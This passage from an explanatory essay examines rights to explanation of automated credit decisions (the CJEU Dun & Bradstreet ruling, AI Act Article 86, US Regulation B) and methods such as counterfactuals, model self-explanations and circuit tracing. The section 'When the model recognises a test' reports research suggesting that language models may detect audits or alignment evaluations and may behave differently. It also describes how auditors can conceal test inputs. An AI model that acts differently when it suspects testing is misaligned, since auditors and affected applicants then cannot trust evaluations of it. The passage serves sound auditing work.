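The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted the phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In 2019 an Austrian court found this too little for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company added nothing, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done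 enough. CK then went to the city's administrative court.

That court suspected that the company's information was false as well as insufficient. The score CK had received showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert advised the court that CK needed the data the company had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

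The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The judges reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right, since people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. They also compared translations of the article, which have a word for "procedure" in Czech and a word for "principles" in Polish where the English has "logic".

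The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A company therefore can't meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the decision in detail. But the model's complexity doesn't excuse the company from giving an explanation. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used in the decision and how.

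The judgment then comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. The CJEU said that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. But the CJEU left that decision to the Vienna court, and "transparent and intelligible" concerns how well the company communicates. The judges didn't say that such information always covers everything the company has to explain.

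If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

### Which explanations would pass?

The judgment sets two main requirements: the explanation must describe what the company actually did, and the person must be able to understand it. The methods discussed so far do not meet them equally well.

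| What the lender provides | Is it about the procedure actually applied? | Can the applicant follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| One valid counterfactual | Partly | Yes |
| Several valid counterfactuals and a list of all the data used | Probably | Yes |
| A surrogate's rule, presented as the lender's own | No | Yes |
| A full trace of a large network | Yes | No |

It is true of the model that an income of £45,000 would have been enough for applicant A, but telling A this doesn't reveal that the lender also used A's debt and years in the job. Bob's explanation to Alice similarly leaves out that the model used her gender. The duty to identify the data would have required him to tell her, so it makes some cherry-picking harder. But the lender can still choose which changes to mention, and a list of data doesn't show which items made a difference.

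A lender that gave B the surrogate "approve if income − debt ≥ 30" as its rule would be describing a procedure it didn't apply. The Vienna court suspected something similar of CK's "equal weighting", which was easy to describe but seemed not to be the calculation behind the refusal. The CJEU said that if the two results did differ, the company had to explain the difference. This does not rule out every simplification, because the judges also quoted official guidelines that ask companies for the reasons or criteria behind a decision, not necessarily the full algorithm. A lender could use the surrogate to find a counterfactual, check it on the real model, and report it.

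The court considers a detailed account of every step insufficient on its own, although people who make the step-by-step complaint think only such an account would be truthful. The court's reasoning depends on the procedure being complex. Our imaginary lender applied only two conditions, so it could send them to A as a short, complete and exact account.

The judgment is harder to apply to a large network, because even the company that runs it may be unable to describe the principles it uses to reach a result. The company can still say what data it supplied, what outcome it trained the network to predict, where it set the threshold, and how certain changes would have affected the result. A national court might accept these facts about the real system as an account of "procedure and principles". If courts ask for more, companies may have to use interpretable models for such decisions, as Rudin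 recommends.

### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*) creates a separate right to explanation for decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of the output" from certain high-risk systems. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual written for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs, includes credit scoring among its examples and notes that the article doesn't tell companies in detail how to comply.

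Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 isn't limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer sees the model's output and then refuses A, running the model with an income of £45,000 shows what output the officer would have seen, but not what the officer would have decided. A counterfactual about the model therefore has to come with an account of how the officer used its output.

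AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, thinks the new right may add little, partly because the CJEU already reads Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU (2023) held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. According to IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the judges wanted to avoid a gap in which the agency owed people no information about the logic and the lender probably didn't have it. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

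It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 already applies. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its main rules for the high-risk systems concerned. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives their new date as 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in a different chapter. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the general date of 2 August 2026 for that chapter, except for one article on confidentiality that already applied. On that reading, people can already use the right. A company might answer that the provision classifying these systems as high-risk was also postponed, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

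### Principal reasons in the United States

The American requirement that lenders give reasons is much older. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, and a statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

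The rule therefore requires neither a counterfactual nor an account of the procedure. A could receive "income" as a reason without learning that £5,000 more would have been enough.

The commentary also allows lenders that use scoring systems to choose reasons by comparing the applicant with other people. They may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just passed. With invented averages in thousands of pounds, the two methods give A different reasons:

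| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Effect of A's income of 40 | Effect of A's debt of 15 | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 20 | −10 | +5 | income |
| Applicants who just passed | 35 | 5 | +5 | −10 | debt |

Both reasons accurately name something the lender scored, for the same application and the same model. The reasons depend on the comparison group, as SHAP explanations did earlier, except that here the official commentary permits either group.

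In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, said in a circular that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau added that post hoc methods only approximate a model, so a lender relying on them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. The Bureau can withdraw a circular, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act, which only Congress can change.

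### Explaining a decision or justifying the rule

These rules help people find out why they received a result. Some scholars think it matters more whether anyone can justify the rule or system that produced the result. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, mentions the calculated grades that replaced final exams for many British school students during the COVID-19 pandemic. The calculation used each school's expected performance, so students at underperforming schools got lower grades. Suppose one of them learned that she would have got a higher grade at another school. That explanation could be accurate, and it would give her even more reason to demand a justification.

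Taylor begins with three purposes of explanations, which are to let people judge whether a decision was fair, keep some control over their own lives, and notice when a system harms society. She accepts that naming difference-makers can often help people keep control, as when a refused mortgage applicant learns what to change. But judging fairness also requires information about other people, because an explanation of one applicant's refusal can't show that the lender requires a lower income from someone else for the same loan.

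She argues that these purposes often call for reasons that opaque systems can't supply. That weakens the case for a right to explanation, because a right's benefits must justify the burden on those who have to provide the explanations. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. Hadfield's focus on whether a decision was justifiable supports a similar conclusion. By contrast, the philosopher Seth Lazar, whose work Taylor discusses, holds that a community must be able to tell whether those who exercise power over it do so legitimately, and that this requires explanations.

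A second reply is that a justification has to cite the actual reasons for the decision. Suppose a lender shows that income minus debt predicts repayment very well, but its network relies on postcodes. The lender has justified a rule it doesn't use. Babic and Cohen make the same objection with their example of the two pilots, and the CJEU's phrase "actually applied" would also rule out the lender's argument as an explanation under the GDPR.

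This reply is convincing against borrowed reasons, but it doesn't show that a justification needs a step-by-step trace. Repayment records, error rates for different groups and tests that change only an applicant's gender are evidence about the network the lender really uses. This evidence can count for or against its use even if nobody can interpret the network.

Good outcomes overall don't show whether the lender treated one person correctly. Suppose B's debt is really £14,000 and the lender's records wrongly say £24,000. The system may be accurate and fair on average, but B needs to know that the debt counted and that the correct figure would have led to approval. B might also object to the rule that people with debts above £20,000 need five years in their job. No counterfactual can answer that objection, because the lender would have to show that the rule predicts repayment well enough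 to justify excluding the people it rejects.

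## Do these methods work on language models?

Suppose the lender replaces its two conditions with a language model that reads a letter from each applicant and answers "approve" or "refuse". An auditor can still alter a letter and run the model again. But the distance between the altered letter and the original is harder to measure, and the model may give different answers to the same letter.

### Altering a text

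The lender's old rule used numbers, which allowed several reasonable measures of distance, but words have no built-in measure. "The waiter was rude" is one word away from "the waiter was not rude", which means the opposite, and two words away from "the server was impolite", which means nearly the same thing. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) say in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that no single measure captures how similar two texts are. They use one that counts edits and another that compares numerical codes for the texts' meanings. Neither can establish that an edit is the smallest one that would change the answer, because nobody can check every possible letter.

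An edit also tends to change several things at once. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) gives the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." An editor who changes "excellent" to "terrible" to criticize the lobster also has to add "excellent" before "decor", or the review no longer praises the decor. An auditor who changes "two years in my job" to "five years" in applicant A's letter may also make A sound older or more settled. If the model's answer changes, the new wording made a difference, but the test doesn't show which of its implications mattered.

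### Running each letter many times

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the lender's model might refuse A's letter in the morning and approve the same letter in the afternoon. "A would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" then has to become a claim about probabilities. To test it, the auditor runs each version of the letter many times. Here are some invented results:

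| Letter | Approvals in 100 runs | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's letter as sent | 30 | – | – |
| Income changed from £40,000 to £45,000 | 75 | +45 points | ±12 points |
| Sentence about A's children removed | 38 | +8 points | ±13 points |

The margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n), where p and q are the two shares of approvals and n is the number of runs per letter. The higher income clearly helps. Removing the sentence about the children might have raised A's chances by as much as 21 points or lowered them by 5, so 100 runs are too few to tell whether mentioning the children hurts A. If 1,000 runs of each letter gave the same shares, the margin would shrink to 4 points and the auditor would have good evidence that mentioning them does hurt A.

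Running each letter only once would tell the auditor very little. If the auditor ran the same letter twice, the model would refuse it and then approve it 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). If the second run used the higher income, the model would refuse the first letter and approve the second only 52.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.75), so nearly half of such tests would miss a large effect.

The auditor could make the test repeatable by switching off the randomness, so that the model always gives its most probable answer. But the model would then refuse both the original letter and the one without the children, which would hide the 8-point difference. If the lender leaves the randomness on, the auditor would also be testing a different system from the lender's.

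*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of language models' explanations often overlook this problem, and that the output of a single run shouldn't be treated as definitive. The clinical study *Beyond Accuracy* illustrates the risk. It added short descriptions of a patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions, and the six models tested changed their answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Each comparison used one answer with a description and one without, so chance may explain some of the changes. Some descriptions also contradicted the question, because the patient's age defaulted to 45 even in a case about a newborn.

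### The effect of a concept

Since one edit can carry several meanings, researchers often study a whole concept, such as the quality of the service in a restaurant review, and average its effect over many texts. For one text, the causal concept effect is

effect = f(x′) − f(x),

where x is the original text, x′ is the text with the concept changed, and f gives the model's probability for each possible answer. Changing A's income had an effect of 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 on the probability of approval. In theory, x′ is the text that the same person would have written if the concept had been different. Nobody can observe that text, so researchers have to find a substitute.

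Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write the substitute texts. The workers started from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable and changed one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise), trying to leave everything else alone. The resulting benchmark, CEBaB, has 15,089 texts. Each text also received five judgements of how positive each aspect was and how many stars the review deserved. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

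The researchers then trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the star ratings. The table shows how much, on average, changing each aspect from negative to positive shifted people's ratings and BERT's predictions.

| Aspect changed | Effect on people's ratings, in stars | Effect on BERT's predictions, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
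| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The aspects have the same order of influence on BERT as on people, but service affects BERT about 45% more strongly. A restaurant owner who assumed that diners respond as BERT does would overspend on service.

CEBaB's main purpose is to test explanation methods. A method has to predict how the model's output will change when, for example, the service described in a review improves, and the researchers compare this prediction with the actual change on the human-edited review. They also tried a very simple alternative: find another customer's review with the wanted combination of aspects, and take the difference between the model's outputs on the two reviews. None of the published methods beat this alternative, although two matched it on some measures of error. A version of SHAP adapted to concepts was among the methods that did worse.

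### Should a language model write the counterfactual?

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) compared two substitutes for human editors. One was asking ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review while keeping the others fixed. The other was training a network to find the existing review that best matched the intended edit. If the edit is to make the service better in the lobster review, a model might write "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", while the match might be another customer's review praising a cosy room, great pizza and good service.

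On CEBaB, the written versions predicted the results for the human-edited reviews much better than the matches did, for all five models being explained. Averaging over ten written versions or ten matches reduced the errors further. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster. Its error fell to 0.09 when the researchers added the human-edited reviews to the pool of possible matches, so it did worse mainly because the pool seldom contains a suitable review.

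A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), reversed this ranking. Its counterfactual texts are designed to follow from a known causal model instead of an editor's judgement. One of its three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants, which the researchers produced as follows.

1. Use a set of equations to draw an applicant's gender, education, work experience and other characteristics, some of which depend on others.
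2. Have GPT-4o write a statement from those characteristics, a template and some invented personal details, with the randomness switched off.
3. Change one characteristic, recalculate those that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the statement again from the same template and details.

The other datasets contain interviews with nurses about violence at work and forum posts describing symptoms. The texts average more than 300 words, far longer than the toy reviews. The table gives each approach's average error on both benchmarks, where zero is perfect. The benchmarks use different texts and models, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

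| Source of the altered text | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes it | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| An existing text with the wanted combination of concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The best trained matching method | 0.52 | 0.34 |

Toker and colleagues also measured how often each approach correctly identified which of two changes would affect the model more. The best matching method was right in 74% of comparisons and the written counterfactuals in 49%. Gat and colleagues had proved that approximate counterfactuals, as they define them, always get this order right on average, but the texts a model writes evidently don't always fit that definition.

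Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate human editors well, and human editors wrote the texts that counted as correct. In LIBERTy, the correct text follows from the equations. If the equations make education depend on gender, changing an applicant's gender may also change her degree. The language model was told which characteristics could change, but not how they would change.

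This explanation is plausible, and it means the two benchmarks partly measure different things. An edited text shows how the model would have judged the same statement from a man, while a LIBERTy text shows how it would have judged the statement the woman would have written if she had been a man, including any differences in her schooling and career. The earlier example of groups X and Y and their past convictions raised the same choice. An auditor who suspects a model reacts to gender itself should edit the text, and doesn't need the equations.

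Matching also had an advantage in LIBERTy that it would lack with a lender's real letters, because the texts it could choose from came from the same equations and the same writer as the correct answers. The gap was smaller when the model being explained was GPT-4o, with an error of 0.48 for the best matching method and 0.58 for written counterfactuals. No approach was accurate enough to rely on for a single applicant.

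The same texts can show how strongly a model reacts to race, gender and age. On the personal statements, GPT-4o reacted less to all three than the equations implied, which Toker and colleagues attribute to the training that companies use to reduce bias. That training can't be the full explanation, because in the nurse interviews GPT-4o reacted to race more strongly than any of the other four models did, and about 50% more strongly than the equations implied.

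### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can also explain its own answers in fluent sentences, which a credit-scoring network can't. One way to check such an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict the model's answers to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, we would expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

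In one example, GPT-4 answered that it might be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. When asked whether pork belly was hard to find in Casablanca, it answered no. Its explanation for the first answer was sensible and factually correct, but it misled people about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

Chen and colleagues had a language model write related questions and asked people to infer GPT-4's answers to them from its explanations. People were right about 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and they did about as well with GPT-3.5's explanations. How convincing people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's answers. Training a model to give explanations that people like might therefore not make the explanations more accurate.

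The figure of 80% has no baseline, since a reader might have guessed many of the answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had five language models predict each answer twice, with and without the explanation. If accuracy is a₀ without it and a₁ with it, the gain is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% has a gain of one third, because it removes 10 of the 30 errors in every 100 predictions.

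The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of cases on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most cases came from real records, and the two cases in each pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11% and 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

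These gains concern outputs, so they don't show that the explanations describe the models' internal steps. Any sensible explanation might help a reader, even one from another model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the leading GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five families of models, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 points larger with a model's own explanations. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that other models lack. The advantage was consistent but small, and an outside model given only the question and the answer could provide most of the benefit.

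Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between carrying straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to carry on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would carry on.

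Such cases suggest that a respectable principle in a model's explanation may mask a social bias, but that wasn't the usual pattern. In the income task, misleading explanations were no more common when a person's sex, race or age changed than when it stayed the same, but they were more common when education or occupation changed. Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most on diabetes, with 43%.

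Part of the remaining error comes from randomness in the models' answers. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly to work out how well a predictor could do if it always knew a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was 78% and the explanations achieved 36%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%. For the other model, it accounts for about a seventh.

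### Asking for the smallest change

A refused applicant might ask the lender's language model directly what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can answer this kind of question. Each task had few enough possible inputs for the researchers to work out the right answer. In one, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 possible people, so the researchers could get the model's answer for all of them and find the smallest change to a person's details that would have changed the answer. The other tasks concerned house prices and heart disease.

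When the seven models were simply asked for a counterfactual, they nearly always gave a valid one. On the income task, 97% of their suggestions flipped the answer on average. But they did this by suggesting huge changes. When OpenAI's o3 had to say what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its answers described the largest house in the dataset, which had four floors and 10,000 square feet. This is like telling A that an income of £1 million and no debt would have been enough.

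The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would flip the answer and explained how they would measure the size of a change. The models now suggested changes that were too small. On the income task, only 36% of their suggestions flipped the answer. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 15% of the time, up from 3%. Rewording the request 20 times did not help the one model tested this way.

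Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they had no stable boundary to report. They asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91% of its failed suggestions failed with every wording. The smallest successful changes lie in or near that band, however, so even a correct one may depend on the question's wording. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since the models built for step-by-step reasoning could nearly always identify which of four houses was closest to a given one.

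The models seemed not to consider how they would answer. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before its suggestions. It compared distances correctly, but treated the boundary as belonging to another system it couldn't inspect. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation.

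This finding is compatible with the more positive one from 2026. An explanation can help a reader predict answers if it names the right features and the right direction, such as "high blood pressure raised the risk", even if it doesn't give the level at which the answer changes. Stating the smallest change requires that level, which the imaginary law school also got wrong.

The evidence is also mixed on whether larger models do better. In the 2025 experiments, more capable models had no clear advantage. But when Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own answers would change, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The choice of models may explain the difference. Kalyvas and colleagues compared models within two families, starting with very small ones, whereas the 2025 study compared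 seven fairly capable models from different companies. The 2026 study of predictions supports this explanation, because size helped among small models but showed no clear trend among the leading companies' models.

Kalyvas and colleagues also report that the models' edits stayed close to the original, which seems to conflict with the mansion examples in the 2025 study. But they measured how much of the original text remained, and couldn't compare an edit with the smallest one that would have worked. In a film review, changing a few words such as "terrible" may be enough to change the model's answer.

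Their most useful result for anyone writing instructions came from asking the model to name the evidence for its answer before editing that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. The explanations therefore looked better by human standards but described the model's behaviour less accurately.

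The success rate also depends on the task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, models had to make a small, realistic change to a medical case that would lead to one particular alternative answer. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid, though the best model succeeded 63% of the time. In one valid attempt, the model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. In a failed attempt, the model changed a man with bowel disease into a woman, which made no difference to the diagnosis. This task is harder than flipping a yes-or-no answer when any change is allowed, and other language models, not doctors, judged whether the changes were realistic.

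Measures of faithfulness can conflict on the same explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two such measures to select a model's most faithful explanations and found that the measures could disagree substantially about which to choose.

Companies have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and newer ones may predict their own behavior more accurately. The lender doesn't have to rely on that, because it can treat any change the model suggests as a guess and test it. It can run the model many times on the altered letter and pass the suggestion on to A only if approval becomes likely enough.

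### When the model recognises a test

Testing a model on altered inputs shows how it makes real decisions only if it treats altered and real inputs alike. Researchers designed classifiers to fool LIME and SHAP, but a language model may respond differently to an altered letter if it detects a test, even if nobody designed it to deceive auditors. A counterfactual that is true of letters in an audit could then be false for letters from applicants.

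Mayne and colleagues (2026) occasionally saw signs that models suspected they were being tested. They call this rare for now but warn that it could distort future results. They also cite a 2025 report by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognises when it is in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its answer.

An auditor can reduce the risk that the model detects a test by making small changes to real letters and sending them through the lender's ordinary system among genuine applications. If the model still detects the test, the auditor may not be able to tell from its answers alone.

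## Is a step-by-step trace of the model more truthful?

If an auditor can't tell from a language model's answers whether it has detected a test, they could examine what happens inside the model. People who complain that counterfactual explanations don't trace the model step by step want an internal account of every decision.

### Every multiplication in order

The most literal trace records every calculation in the order the program performed it. Applicant A's trace would be short: 40 − 15 = 25, which is less than 30, so the program refuses the application. For a neural network, the trace is mostly a list of multiplications and additions. A typical language model with ten billion parameters performs roughly ten billion multiplications for each word it reads or writes. A person checking one multiplication per second without stopping would need more than 300 years to check those for a single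 word.

A step-by-step trace of the model is complete and true. Anyone who runs the model can record one, so in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about these models, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out. But these facts don't help people understand the model. A refused applicant couldn't tell from ten billion multiplications whether their debt had affected the decision. The obvious way to find out would be to run the model again with the debt changed.

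A trace that people can read has to combine many calculations into a few steps and leave out the rest.

### Two lenders that always agree

Suppose two lenders both approve an applicant exactly when income exceeds debt by at least 30, and ignore years in the job. One subtracts the debt from the income. The other looks up the minimum income in a table with a row for every debt its form accepts, including these:

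| Debt | Minimum income |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40 |
| 15 | 45 |
| 24 | 54 |

The lenders' models give the same output for every input, so no what-if question about inputs can tell them apart. The inventors of LIME consider it an advantage that their method gives such models the same explanation. Geiger and colleagues object that LIME therefore reveals nothing meaningful about the causal steps between input and output.

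Knowing the steps lets an engineer predict what would happen if the program changed. If someone mistypes the minimum income for a debt of 15 as 35, the lender with the table will approve A, and decisions will change only for people with that debt. The lender that subtracts has no such entry, and a mistake in its threshold of 30 would affect people with every level of debt. Someone looking for faults therefore needs to know which program is running, but A doesn't as long as the program stays the same.

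### How researchers trace a large model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. One of their best-known methods comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied it to a small 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

Both models process text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between words, and a block of artificial neurons transforms it. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret.

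1. **Build a replacement model.** Researchers train a substitute for the blocks of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce each block's output. It has up to 30 million units called features, and the training penalizes it for activating many at once. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely.
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** Researchers add back whatever the substitute got wrong and copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes.
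3. **Draw an attribution graph.** Its points are the words in the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. Each arrow has a weight, which is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by the strength of the connection. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to that feature's input.
4. **Prune the graph.** A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine points in ten and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.
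5. **Intervene on the original model.** Researchers suppress or reverse a group of features in the original model and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59. The graph showed one path that worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others that estimated the size of the total. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed but the estimate of the size did not, as expected from the graph. The new digit, 8, is also the last digit of 9 plus 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the idea of separate paths better than it supports any exact account of what each path computes.

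### What the traces miss

Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely their replacement models matched the originals.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next word | 50% |
| Error in reproducing the outputs of the neuron blocks, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| The same error for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of suppressing it in the original | 0.72 |

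The researchers made the test behind the 50% figure deliberately hard by using only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The correlation suggests that the graphs are a useful guide to the effects of an intervention. But when the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the version corrected for one prompt, the effects were similar one layer later and then grew further apart in later layers.

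Some graphs leave out the most important part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that responds to text after "(b)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention, which the method copies without explaining. In another case, the model refused a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost all the points in the graph for the disguised words were corrections, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

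Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that handles images as well as text, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one step of generation, not a whole image.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a closer match. The replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next word as the original 98.7% of the time. This figure is from a small set of prompts about one kind of task, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 50%.

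Matching each block of neurons doesn't guarantee that the whole replacement model behaves like the original. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), models with transcoders matched the original's predictions less closely than models that kept a sparse version of the original neurons, even though the transcoders reproduced the individual blocks about as well as some of the sparse versions.

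The features also don't always match the ones the model uses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this on a network whose true features were known. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder's features scored 0.71 on average, and those from sparse autoencoders, another common method, scored 0.47. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still thought it was unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

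### The replacement model is a surrogate

A replacement model is a kind of surrogate, so the dispute over simplification applies to it too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the resulting explanation primarily describes the replacement, and holds for the original model only if the replacement is faithful. Anyone who rejects LIME because surrogates are sometimes wrong can't consistently accept an attribution graph just because it shows internal steps.

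The graph has better support than an ordinary surrogate because the replacement model has to match the original at every layer, not only in its final output, and because researchers test what the graph shows on the original model. For example, one graph shows a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model outputs "Austin". When researchers replace that feature with one for California in the original model, the model outputs "Sacramento".

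That check is a counterfactual that changes an internal state instead of an input. It works like FAX, which uses unreliable tools to suggest claims and the target model to confirm them. So the most trustworthy part of circuit tracing relies on the same kind of evidence as the counterfactual explanations that critics want it to replace.

The checks are fairly rough. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, chose the layers where the change had the greatest effect, and looked mainly at whether other features and outputs went up or down. They also warn that a transcoder could reproduce its training data perfectly by a different mechanism from the model's, then fail on unfamiliar inputs.

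*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy called Jacobian matching, which also trains the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the original does. This should rule out some false matches. But two programs that give the same output for every input also respond identically to every small change, so Jacobian matching couldn't distinguish the lender that subtracts from the one with the table.

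### A test for simple accounts of complex models

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a simple algorithm describes what happens inside a network. The algorithm passes if changing one of its internal values always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose we think it first computes x + y, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds z. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record those neurons' activity. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace those neurons' activity with the recorded activity. If we are right, the neurons now hold 4 + 5 = 9, so the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

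An output of 12 would not be enough to confirm the account, because two rival accounts also predict it. Recording from (4, 7, 9) instead would distinguish all three.

| Sum the neurons might hold | Output after recording from (4, 5, 6) | Output after recording from (4, 7, 9) |
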